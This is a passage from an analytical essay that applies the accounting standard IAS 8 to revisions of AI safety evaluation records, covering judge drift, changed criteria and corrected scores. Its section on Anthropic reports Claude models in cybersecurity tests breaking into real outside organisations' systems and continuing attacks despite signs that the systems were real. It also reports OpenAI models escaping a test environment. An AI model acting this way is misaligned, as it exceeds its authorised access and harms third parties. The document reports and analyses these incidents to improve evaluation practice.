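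Re-scoring only part of the data caused a further problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, which they sort using Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the models' output but kept the old sorting, the models looked less toxic than they did after a full re-scoring, because the "toxic" group still included thousands of prompts that the newer version scored as mild.

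Without version numbers or release notes, outsiders could not tell whether Google had removed false alarms or adopted a more tolerant definition of toxicity. The old figures need different treatment in each case, as the first section explained.

Judge models can change in the same way, because evaluators often use them through an online service whose provider can update them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (a different Zhang), had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The effect of the newer version varied between models, so evaluators can't correct for updates by always adjusting scores in the same direction. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Gemma looked stricter on a small set of test cases, but on a larger pool the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer Mistral gave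 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific assessment of each one.

The Mistral result is the most worrying because an average would hide it. The newer version gave the proposals the same score, and its average was somewhat more lenient. A developer might be able to correct for the leniency, but no correction can recover the differences between the proposals. These were research proposals rather than safety tests, and the same Mistral model worked normally on code reviews, so the failure might not occur in safety scoring. Newer judges are not reliably more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on three sets of labelled comparisons and found no significant improvement from any release to the next.

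Some evidence suggests that replacing a judge can be harmless. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges retrained on newer models' responses could replace older judges with little loss of accuracy on older responses. But the judges in that study were trained for the task and could be checked against known answers, and safety evaluators often have neither advantage.

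A team that sees its score fall needs to know whether the model or the judge has changed. The solution that Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes is to have the judge keep re-grading a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Nothing about those items changes, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In Li's main experiment this method detected the replacement of one Gemini model with another in all 60 runs. (Correcting the scores afterwards is a separate problem.)

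A fixed judge can stop agreeing with the intended policy because users, policies or the cases themselves have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". ForbiddenQuestions' scorer may be an example. Its judge model can no longer distinguish between current models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that this shows the danger of validating a judge once and never rechecking it. Freezing the scorer therefore keeps old labels stable but does not guarantee that new labels mean the same thing.

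### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

In the mental health and emotional reliance tests described in the previous section, OpenAI judged an existing model by a new harm taxonomy that it had worked on with clinicians. The August version of ChatGPT's default model did worse on these tests than on the eleven older categories in the same table of OpenAI's addendum. Its scores on the older categories ranged from 65.3% to 93.3%.

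The gap cannot be attributed to the new criteria alone, because the prompts were also new. Even for self-harm, which OpenAI was already testing for, scores vary with the test. The addendum gives the August version 87.4% on one self-harm test and 80.5% on another, while OpenAI's accompanying post gives it 77% on a third. The third test is stricter because it checks that a response complies with the behaviour OpenAI wants, while the addendum's tests check only that it is not unsafe. To isolate the effect of the criteria, OpenAI would have to grade the same responses by both the old and the new standard, and neither document reports such a comparison.

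The criteria matter even more when OpenAI estimates how common a problem is among its users. In the post, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported number. If a revised definition included another 7 users in every 10,000, the estimate would double without any change in users' conversations.

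## What do accountants do when a standard changes?

A company's annual accounts usually show each figure next to the previous year's, so that readers can see whether profit has risen or fallen. The comparison misleads if the company calculated the two figures by different rules. Companies that follow international standards deal with this under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, or IAS 8. (The IASB, or International Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards known as IFRS.)

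An invented company reported a profit of 100 last year and, after adopting a new accounting policy, 99 this year. Under the new policy, last year's profit would have been 88, so profit rose by 11, or 12.5%. The reported figures show a 1% fall because they were measured under different policies. The false deterioration from model A to model B in the first section has the same cause.

Because this company changed a policy, it would normally replace the 100 with 88 when it reports last year's profit again. If it had only revised an estimate, it would leave the 100 unchanged. If the 100 had been an error, the company would correct it and tell readers about the mistake.

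### Policies, estimates and errors

An accounting policy is a principle, rule or practice that a company applies in preparing its accounts. For example, a shop that bought identical lamps at different prices needs a policy on which purchase price to deduct when it sells one. It might assume that it sells the oldest lamps first, or use the average price. Switching between these methods changes the reported profit, even though the shop has sold the same lamps for the same money.

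A company may change an accounting policy only if a standard requires it, or if the new policy gives readers reliable and more relevant information. It then applies the new policy retrospectively, as if it had always been in force. The company recalculates last year's figures and adjusts the opening balance of equity (the owners' stake in the company) for the effect on years before that. If a new standard has its own transition rules, the company follows those instead.

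Many other figures in the accounts are estimates, since nobody knows exactly how long a machine will last or how many customers will fail to pay. Suppose a company buys a machine for 100, expects it to last ten years, and charges 10 a year against profit. After four years, with 60 still to charge, its engineers conclude that the machine will last only four more years. The company charges 15 a year from then on and leaves the four earlier charges at 10, which is called prospective application. The IASB reasons that a change of estimate comes from new information or new circumstances, and so does not relate to earlier periods.

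An old figure counts as an error only if the company misused, or failed to use, reliable information that was available when it approved the accounts for publication. The company must also be one that could reasonably have been expected to obtain and use that information. Arithmetic mistakes, misapplied policies, overlooked facts and fraud can all meet this test.

The test separates errors from estimates that turned out wrong. If a customer goes bankrupt without warning after the accounts are published, the unpaid bill leads to a change of estimate. If a letter about the customer's insolvency was already in the company's files and nobody read it, last year's figure was an error.

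The IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 8* (2003) comes with a worked example of an error at a fictional company, Beta. During 20X2, Beta finds that its stock at the end of 20X1 included goods worth 6,500 that it had already sold. Its records therefore charged the 6,500 against profit in 20X2 instead of 20X1. Without a correction, profit would appear to fall by 12.5%, from the 14,000 reported for 20X1 to 12,250 in 20X2. After the correction, it rises by 78%, from 9,450 to 16,800. The correction moves the cost to the right year and leaves the two-year total at 26,250.

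Companies must correct errors like this in the first accounts they publish after discovering them. The duty covers only material errors, meaning those that could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. Judging which errors are material leaves some room for abuse.

### Doubtful cases and new kinds of business

Policies and estimates are not always easy to tell apart. If a company starts to value an investment property at market value instead of cost, it has changed the basis of measurement, which is a change of policy. If it keeps using market value but adopts a better technique for estimating it, that is a change of estimate, unless the old technique was an error.

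When it is difficult to distinguish a change in accounting policy from a change in estimate, paragraph 35 of IAS 8 requires the company to treat it as a change in estimate, which leaves the old figures as they are. This saves work and avoids arguments, but readers may then compare two years that the company measured differently. The paragraph covers only this kind of doubt, so a company that is unsure whether it made an error cannot use it to avoid a correction.

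A common borderline case is a change in the formula a company uses to spread the cost of a machine over the machine's life. Companies usually change the formula because they have new information about how the machine wears out, although the formula itself looks like a policy. According to KPMG's handbook on the US rules, *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025), US companies also treat this as a change of estimate, but they must show that the new formula is preferable. By contrast, KPMG considers it a change of policy when an investment company moves from a method with no estimation to one that requires it, and the company has to apply that change retrospectively.

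Under paragraph 16, a company does not change its accounting policy when it adopts one for events that have not occurred before. Suppose an airline launches its first loyalty scheme and has to decide how to account for unused points. There were no points last year, so it has no earlier figures to recalculate. It is also not a change of policy if earlier transactions of this kind were too small to matter, or if the new ones differ from them in substance. Profit may still change when the scheme starts, but because the business has changed, not the policy.

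### When a company cannot recalculate

IAS 8 excuses a company from recalculating an old figure only if doing so is "impracticable", meaning the company cannot do it after making every reasonable effort. The obvious reason is missing data. Delta, another of the IASB's fictional companies, decides to account separately for the components of its buildings and equipment. Its old records are not detailed enough, and an engineering survey gives the components' current values but no reliable basis for estimating their original cost. Delta therefore applies the new policy from the start of 20X2 and explains in a note why it left earlier years unchanged.

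A company that can recover some of the data has to apply the new method as far back as it can. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the IASB's American counterpart, established the present US rules in *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005). That document gives the example of a company that changes how it values its stock in 20X4 but has the necessary records only from 20X1. The company applies the new method from 20X1 onwards and carries forward the old closing balance for 20X0.

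Recalculation can be impracticable even when the records survive. A policy may depend on what managers intended at the time, such as whether they meant to keep an investment or sell it, and managers who already know how the investment performed cannot answer objectively. The old figure may also require a large estimate, with no way to separate what was knowable then from what people learned later. The need for an estimate does not make recalculation impracticable by itself, because accountants routinely make estimates for past periods. According to FASB, companies need not have documents from the period to show that the information would have been available.

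Companies can't avoid recalculating past figures just because the work is expensive. In 2002 the IASB proposed to exempt companies from recalculations that involved "undue cost or effort", but it dropped the idea after public comment. It concluded that companies would apply such a test inconsistently, and that it should weigh costs against benefits itself when writing a standard. It has sometimes decided that recalculation isn't worthwhile. The IASB's *Transitional provisions* explains why one amendment, which applied to contracts that companies had not yet completed, barred them from restating the previous year. The board thought the information would be costly to obtain and probably not useful enough to justify the cost.

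### The ban on hindsight

Even when a company can recalculate an old figure, paragraph 53 forbids it to use hindsight. The IASB gives the example of a company whose accounts misstated what it owed employees for accumulated sick leave. After the company published the accounts, there was an unusually severe influenza season. The company must correct its miscalculation but ignore the influenza.

Suppose the company recorded a liability of 40 instead of 50 because of an arithmetic mistake, and influenza later raised the actual cost to 70. Accountants would correct the earlier year's figure to 50. They would record the other 20 in the year of the influenza, because nobody could have known about it when the company closed the earlier year's books.

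When the IASB revised IAS 8, some of those who commented argued that restating old accounts was an unjustified use of hindsight. The IASB replied that its definition of an error excludes hindsight, because the definition covers only information that the company had, or should have had, when it published the accounts. This is a good answer for errors, but it does not cover changes of policy. Applying a new policy retrospectively, however, does not imply that the company did anything wrong. The company applies the new method to the facts and expectations of the time so that readers can compare the two years.

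### What companies have to disclose

A recalculated figure is of limited use to readers who don't know why it changed. The IASB therefore requires different explanations for different kinds of change:

| Reason for the change | Figures for earlier years | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A new standard | The standard's own transition rules apply; if it has none, the company recalculates | The standard's title, the nature of the change, any transition rules that apply, and the amount of the adjustment |
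| A voluntary change of policy | The company recalculates | The nature of the change, why the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information, and the amount of the adjustment |
| A change of estimate | Unchanged | The nature of the change, and its effect on this year and, if the company can estimate it, on later years |
| An error | The company corrects them | The nature of the error and the amount of the correction |

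When a company changes an accounting policy, it must disclose, as far as it can, how much the change adjusts each affected line of the accounts in each year shown. When it corrects an error, it must do the same for each earlier year shown. It must also give the total effect on years before those shown. If recalculating past figures was impracticable, it must explain why, and say how and from what date it applied the new policy or corrected the error.

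In the profit example, the note would show that the new policy reduced last year's profit by 12 and list the lines that account for the difference, so readers can work out the original 100 from the new accounts. However, the company does not have to repeat the explanation in later years. Someone who notices a jump in a ten-year series may have to find the accounts for the year of the change to learn the cause.

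If the IASB has issued a standard that is not yet in force and a company has not yet applied it, the company must also disclose that fact, along with whatever it knows or can reasonably estimate about the likely effect. Paragraph 31 suggests giving the standard's title, the nature of the coming change, the date the standard becomes compulsory, the date the company plans to adopt it, and either a discussion of the expected effect or a statement that the company cannot yet estimate it.

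Companies are now giving such warnings about IFRS 18, a standard on the presentation of accounts that applies to years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. *ESMA enforcement priorities published*, from Finland's financial regulator FIN-FSA, reports that ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, has urged companies to assess carefully how IFRS 18 will affect their accounts, performance measures and reporting systems. Companies under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a similar duty. They also disclose other significant consequences they expect, such as a technical breach of a loan agreement, an example KPMG gives. A loan may require a minimum profit, for instance, and a new standard can push the reported profit below that minimum even though the business has not changed.

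### Full and modified transition

IFRS 15, which took effect in 2018, changed how companies decide when to count revenue from customers. The IASB let companies choose between two methods of adopting the standard, and it calls both retrospective.

Under the full method, a company recalculates the earlier years in its accounts. Under the modified method, it leaves last year's figures unchanged and adjusts the current year's opening balance of retained earnings (the profits it has kept from earlier years) by the total effect of the new standard up to that point. It may limit the calculation to contracts that are still incomplete at the start of the current year. It must also disclose how much each line of the current year's accounts differs from what it would have been under the old standards, and explain any significant changes.

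Suppose the company in the profit example is adopting IFRS 15, and its profit this year would have been 110 under the old rules:

| Profit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 88 |
| This year | 110 | 99 |

Both methods report the 100 and the 99, but they show different growth rates, both correct. The full method also reports the 88, which shows that profit rose by 12.5% under the new rules, while the modified method reports the 110 instead, which shows that it rose by 10% under the old ones.

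Showing this year's and last year's results under both the old and new rules would let the reader see whether the new rules have changed the trend as well as the level. When a company voluntarily changes a policy, IAS 8 normally requires it to disclose the adjustment for the current year as well as for earlier ones, which gives the reader all four figures. Companies that chose the full retrospective method for IFRS 15 did not have to disclose the adjustment for the current year.

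The modified method makes the accounts easier to misread. Last year's profit of 100 still appears next to this year's 99, and only readers who find the note will know that the new rules caused the fall. Adding up the two years can also mislead. If the difference of 12 is revenue that the old rules counted last year and the new rules count this year, both the 100 and the 99 include it. The company corrects for this in retained earnings, but not in either year's profit.

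The full method avoids both problems, but it is more work for the company. The IASB allowed several shortcuts, so the recalculated figures are not always exactly what the new rules would have produced. For example, companies could skip contracts that began and ended in the same year. For completed contracts with a variable price, they could use hindsight to a limited extent, taking the final price instead of estimating what they would have expected earlier. Companies had to disclose which shortcuts they used and, as far as reasonably possible, describe their likely effect.

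Offering a choice also made it harder to compare companies. If one company restated last year's revenue and its competitor did not, an investor could not compare their growth without adjusting one set of figures. The notes to the accounts sometimes explained the change poorly. The UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how a sample of companies explained the transition in their half-year accounts and concluded that several kinds of disclosure could be improved.

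The modified method disrupts year-to-year comparison for only one year, because the next accounts will show two years under the new rules. Anyone who follows the company for longer still has a break in the series between the 100 and the 99. Under the full method, the break comes earlier, before the first year the company recalculated.

Until the IASB revised IAS 8 in 2003, companies could instead put the whole adjustment into the current year's profit. US rules generally required this for voluntary changes until FASB replaced them in 2005. If the adjustment in the example is 12, this year's profit would be 87, and the accounts would show a 13% fall even though profit rose under either set of rules. Supporters argued that a change in profit is hard to overlook, and that every gain or loss should pass through profit at some point. The IASB answered that the notes could make the change prominent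 enough, and that it mattered more for each year's profit to reflect that year's events.

### Where the US rules differ

FASB wrote its 2005 statement, now ASC 250, partly to bring US rules closer to IAS 8, and the two treat policies, estimates and errors in broadly the same way. The most important difference is that ASC 250 has no exemption for errors that are impracticable to correct. FASB considered one but decided that a company could not claim that its accounts followed US rules while leaving a known error in them. IAS 8 allows the exemption when the records no longer exist, but a known error may then remain in the earlier figures.

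A US company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy has to show that the new one is preferable. KPMG notes that companies regulated by the SEC also need, in some cases, a letter from their independent accountant agreeing that it is. These requirements make it harder to change policies for convenience, though they may also discourage worthwhile changes.

The two systems also differ in how much of the past companies must show. International standards require figures for at least one earlier year. According to EY's *US GAAP versus IFRS Accounting Standards* (2026), the SEC typically requires public companies to show three years of profits, so a retrospective change there often means recalculating two earlier years. Only international standards require an extra balance sheet for the start of the earliest comparative year if a retrospective change materially affects it. Under US rules,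 readers have to rely on the notes for the effect on opening balances.

FASB also reserves the word "restatement" for the correction of errors. Some commenters on its proposal worried that frequently reissuing old accounts would reduce investors' confidence, especially if readers could not tell a change of policy from a mistake. Separate terms help only readers who know the difference, but they at least prevent a company from describing a correction as routine.

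Finally, US rules cover payments based on a profit that is later recalculated. In FASB's example, a company contributes 10% of its profit before tax to a fund for employees. At the start of 20X7 it changes how it values its stock, and recalculating 20X6 under the new method raises that year's net profit from 540 to 576. The employees would have received 6 more under the new method, and the company decides to pay them the difference in 20X7. It records the 6 as a cost of 20X7, the year it changed its policy, and the recalculated accounts for 20X6 still show the original contribution of 100. IAS 8 does not specifically address such payments.

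## Which accounting rules carry over to AI safety records?

OpenAI's 2026 system cards contain changes that an accountant would recognise as a new policy, a new estimate and a corrected error. Most of the treatments in IAS 8, the accounting standard for such changes, would work for them, and OpenAI already follows some. But developers often publish too little detail for a reader to tell which kind of change has happened.

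### New policies, graders and datasets

The criteria of a safety test are like an accounting policy because they determine how the same events are turned into a figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that scores missing from its table are generally not comparable with those in it, and the later Astra card repeats this warning. The corresponding paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months before the GPT-5.6 card, warned only that values for earlier models might vary slightly.

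The newer warning is useful, but IAS 8 would require much more. A company that changes an accounting policy has to say what it changed and how much each affected figure moved. OpenAI says its policies, graders and datasets may have changed, but it doesn't say which of them changed for self-harm, for instance, or how large the effect was. An auditor would not accept a company telling shareholders only that its methods evolve and that they should not compare this year's profit with last year's.

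OpenAI partly makes up for this by publishing new scores for earlier models alongside those for new models. These scores come from the latest versions of the earlier models, whereas retrospective application under IAS 8 means recalculating last year's profit from last year's transactions. OpenAI's comparison figures may therefore reflect new criteria, an updated model and chance variation together. They are suitable for choosing between the models on offer today, but they can't show how safe an earlier model was at launch.

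OpenAI handled one change to its HealthBench test much better. HealthBench awards points for meeting the criteria in a rubric, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI therefore began to adjust the scores for length. On the main version of the test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. OpenAI applied the adjustment to earlier models too, and kept the unadjusted scores in brackets. The GPT-5.6 card shows how much the choice matters:

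| HealthBench score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,764. GPT-5.1 leads by almost nine points without the length adjustment and trails by six with it. Readers have all four figures and a reason for the change, which is what IAS 8 requires when a company voluntarily changes an accounting policy.

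In the same passage of the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI says it also moved to an updated implementation of HealthBench and recomputed earlier models' scores. This time it gives neither the old scores nor the size of the change, so a reader who finds a different figure in an older card cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the new implementation.

New tests fit the accounting categories badly. They differ from a company's first policy for a new kind of event, because people were already having delusional or emotionally dependent conversations with ChatGPT before OpenAI wrote its October 2025 tests for them. An airline that had run a loyalty scheme for years without accounting for unused points would have made an error, but OpenAI's earlier scores contained no such error because OpenAI never claimed that they covered these conversations. OpenAI still ran the new tests on the August version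 of the model, much as a company applies a new policy to the previous year.

### A new name and a merged category

OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing what it covers. The category includes graphic or gratuitously gory content but excludes violent roleplay and help with violent acts, so the old name was misleading. Renaming a line in a company's accounts does not require recalculating it, and neither does renaming a safety score.

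Readers still need the note, because the score fell when the name changed. GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable responses in 70.3% of the gore cases, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI put both models through the same test, so the new name cannot explain the difference, but someone tracing "violence" through older cards could easily think it does.

OpenAI also merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests to remove overlaps. A merged score depends on how many cases come from each category, and an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other. When a company merges two lines of its accounts, it can add up last year's amounts and show a merged figure for both years. Test scores are percentages, which can't simply be added, so a reader would need the number of cases in each category and a list of the duplicates to merge the old scores. OpenAI avoided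 this problem for the models in its table by scoring them all on the merged test, but older models have no equivalent figure.

### Forecasts

Most safety results are counts of labelled responses, so few resemble an accounting estimate. OpenAI's forecasts of unsafe output are an exception. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and labelled the results automatically. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

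If the actual rate turns out to be 12, the forecast of 8.6 was not necessarily a mistake. OpenAI should leave the original figure in the card and use the new information in its next forecast, as a company does when it revises its estimate of a machine's useful life.

An old forecast is mainly useful for checking how good the forecasting was. OpenAI could not fairly compare GPT-5.5's actual rates with the forecasts in that model's card because it had changed its simulation method too much. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. An accountant might call the comparison impracticable, but IAS 8 allows this only after every reasonable effort has been made. OpenAI does not say whether it could have run the old method again.

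### Corrections with and without a notice

The clearest error is the misconfiguration behind Astra's original HealthBench scores, which OpenAI corrected on 22 September 2026. A developer can find a wrong setting by checking, so it meets IAS 8's definition of an error.

IAS 8 would require OpenAI to disclose the nature of the error and the amount of the correction, but its note neither explains the misconfiguration nor shows the old values. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, while the corrected card gives 64.7%. If the misconfiguration accounts for the difference, the correction increased Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

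Other figures changed without notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. Astra's listed score on an internal test of hallucination, or false statements, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On a mathematics test, the score listed for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, software and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

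That may well be true. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, whose scores on HealthBench Professional rose. But without an explanation, readers cannot tell a corrected mistake from a run with better results. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise its results. IAS 8 has a similar rule.

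The accounting definition of an error also depends on a fixed date, the day the company approved its accounts for publication. OpenAI published the Astra announcement, withdrew it and published it again within an afternoon. It then changed the system card on three days in September. Unless each version is dated, nobody can say what the developer should have known when it published a given figure.

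### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later, and within a week it had published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

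All six were security exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic later revised both the count and the diagnosis. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found a set with internet access that its first scan had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, although the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million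 with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Even the count of four depends on a definition. It leaves out a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model in that case had internet access by design.

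In September Anthropic also withdrew its original diagnosis. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real. The other is recklessness, in which they kept trying to complete the task even when doing so could cause harm.

The old transcripts correctly recorded what the models did, but the description of the test as cut off from the internet was false. Anthropic says that neither it nor the partner that built the exercises knew this before July. It also accepts that checking the connections beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem, and that both sides could have read the logs more thoroughly. The information was therefore available, and an evaluator could reasonably have been expected to obtain it, so the false description counts as an error under IAS 8. The error affects every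 score that assumed an isolated environment.

The July count of three is harder to classify. The January transcripts were already in Anthropic's possession, like the unread letter about a customer's insolvency in the previous section. But Anthropic had searched quickly so that it could disclose promptly, and it warned that the report reflected its current understanding. Another accounting standard, IFRS 3, allows a company that buys another to report provisional values and revise them for up to a year in light of facts that already existed on the day of the purchase. The count of three is best read as a provisional figure of this kind, though Anthropic never said when it would become final.

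The change of diagnosis fits the accounting rules worst. Anthropic had not redefined misalignment, since it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards. Some of the evidence was new, because researchers restarted the models from points in the old transcripts and altered what they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, did not meaningfully change its actions when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody had these results in July, so they cannot make the July diagnosis an error. But Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It could have seen that in July. IAS 8 deals with amounts and has no category for an explanation that was partly overtaken by new evidence and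 partly overstated from the start.

The incidents also affect how people should read older system cards. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. The published scores can still be right for the tests Anthropic did run, so they don't need to be restated. The overall assessment needs a note pointing to the incidents.

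Someone who reads only the July report will find the diagnosis that Anthropic has since withdrawn, along with a dated correction about the name of an OpenAI test.

### Judges that know more than the raters did

Re-scoring old responses with a newer judge model can easily break IAS 8's ban on hindsight, because the judge's training data may include information that no rater had when the responses were given.

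OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a judge that searches the web for factual errors. Human raters agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the raters did. Suppose a developer uses a similar judge in 2026 to re-score responses that human raters passed in 2024, and it marks more of them as wrong.

Some of those responses will contain false claims that the raters could have looked up. If the raters were required to check, the old label was an error and the developer should correct it. Other responses were true when the model gave them. A reply that correctly named a company's chief executive in 2024 may be out of date by 2026, and a judge that relies on the web in 2026 could mark it wrong. The ban on hindsight applies here unchanged, so the judge should use the facts of 2024.

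A response that was harmful in 2024, when nobody could have known, is harder to classify. Suppose a model recommended taking two medicines together that year, and doctors discovered a dangerous interaction in 2025. The accounting rule would leave the old label alone, which is fair to the raters and the developer. But the combination was dangerous all along, and a hospital that still uses the model needs to know. Accountants can leave the old figure alone because the unexpected cost appears in a later year's accounts, but a safety record won't show the danger unless somebody adds it. The record should therefore keep the 2024 label and add a second one, dated 2026, with the reason.

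Enforcing the ban on hindsight is difficult. An evaluator can limit a judge model's searches to pages published before the response, but cannot remove what the model learned in training. Company managers have the same problem, and IAS 8 sometimes excuses them from recalculating past figures for this reason. An AI evaluator who has kept a judge model from 2024 can use that instead, because its training data doesn't cover later events. If the old and new judges disagree, someone still has to read the response, since the disagreement may come from the newer judge's greater skill, not from hindsight.

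### Where the analogy breaks

An independent body writes IAS 8, but OpenAI writes its own safety policies, builds the tests for them, chooses the graders and reports the scores. No outside standard-setter decides when the criteria should change, so nearly every change an AI developer makes is voluntary. This is a reason to borrow the stricter part of the accounting rules, which requires companies to justify a voluntary change of policy and disclose its effect.

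Developers also have no equivalent of a statutory audit. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information, but it did so voluntarily, after the incidents, and for an initial eight weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It cautioned that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence, partly because the testing period was short. Outside testers like these report their own findings and do not certify the developer's figures. Publishing the responses and criteria, where that is safe, would at least let others repeat the scoring.

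Safety scores have no common unit, so a developer cannot offset more self-harm failures with fewer gore failures the way an accountant offsets a loss with an equal gain. They also have no total, like profit, against which to measure the size of an error. Materiality still makes sense because it depends on whether an error could influence a reader's decision. A correction of 1.3 points that leaves Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol will probably influence few people, but a false statement that a test had no internet access could influence many, even though that error cannot be expressed as a percentage.

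Some bookkeeping omissions are discovered because the totals stop agreeing. The cost that the fictional company Beta left out of one year's accounts turned up in the next year's. When Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident, there was no mismatched total to reveal it. Developers could build a weaker check by counting runs. The number started should equal the number stored, and every stored run should be either in the search or on a list of exclusions with reasons. Such a list would not have proved that Anthropic was wrong to leave out the January run, but METR or anyone else could have used it to decide where to look.

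Model outputs are partly random, so an accurate record of one run can mislead readers about how the model usually behaves. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

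Published percentages have the same problem. OpenAI gave three figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a target planted outside its assigned task: 48.2% in the Astra announcement, 55.4% in the main part of the card, and 59.6% in an appendix, after a slight update to the test. The descriptions of what counts as an attack also vary. A developer that has to re-run a model should repeat the test and report the spread of the results.

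Retired models are less of a problem for the analogy. A developer that can no longer run a model can apply new criteria as far back as the stored responses go and explain why it stopped there, as IAS 8 requires of a company with incomplete records. The American rules are the better guide for errors, since they require a company to correct a known error even if the records are gone. A developer that cannot calculate the right score for a retired model can still mark the old score as wrong.

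Finally, correcting a figure cannot undo a release. Companies also make payments based on profits they later revise, but a developer that lets people download a model cannot recall every copy. Even withdrawing a model from the developer's own servers does not undo harm the model has already caused. The old figure must stay in the record because the decision to release the model was based on it. The correction also has to reach the people who relied on that figure, and publishing a new table may not be enough.

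### Choosing a treatment

One revision can combine several changes. The repair of the robot leaderboard VLA-Arena, for example, both fixed a bug and changed the definition of a fall. The developer should separate such changes as far as possible and then work through these rules in order. In every case, the developer should keep the original figure with its date and criteria.

1. If new facts show that the record misdescribes the test or what the model did, correct the description, date the correction, and review every score and conclusion that relied on it.
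2. If the figure was wrong under the criteria of its own day, and the evaluator had or should have had the information to get it right, treat it as an error. Publish the old and new values, explain what went wrong, and tell the people who relied on the old one.
3. If only a name changed, keep the figure and give both names.
4. If the criteria changed, keep the old figure as correct under the old criteria and re-score the stored responses under the new ones. If the responses are gone, re-run the same version of the model and label the result as a new run. If that is impossible too, mark a break in series and explain why.
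5. If the label changed only because of later knowledge, keep it and add a new one with its own date.
6. If the figure was a forecast, leave it and print the actual result beside it.
7. If the cause remains unclear, publish both figures and say so. IAS 8 settles doubts about whether a change is one of policy or estimate by leaving past figures alone, but in a safety record that could leave a known problem out of sight.

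## How should criteria and results be versioned?

The rules at the end of the previous section assume that the developer still has its old responses and knows how it scored them. The developer needs all 1,000 responses to re-score model A under criteria v2. Nobody can tell from the published count of 40 which responses were unsafe or how close the other 960 came to the cut-off.

### What to keep

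NAAIMES, the international evaluators' network, considers summary statistics not enough on their own. It advises evaluators to keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge model, and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which is run by the government department ISED, also wants evaluators to disclose the judge model's prompt and version, or the rubric they gave to human raters (ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*).

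A record that someone can re-score years later needs a little more:

| What to store | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| The full response, including every tool call and who made it | New criteria apply to the response itself |
| The prompt, any earlier messages and relevant facts about the user | The same reply can be safe for one request or user and unsafe for another |
| The model snapshot, provider and settings | They identify what produced the response and make a re-run possible |
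| The definition of harm and the rubric, word for word | Without them, nobody can tell what a label meant |
| The scorer's exact version and instructions | Scorers can disagree widely about the same response |
| The raw rating and the cut-off | The developer can move the cut-off without grading again |
| Human labels, including disagreements | They provide a check on each new judge model |
| The dates of the response and the label | Facts and criteria both change |
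| The purpose of the run, and any episodes that went unscored | Trial runs and missing grades can distort a total |

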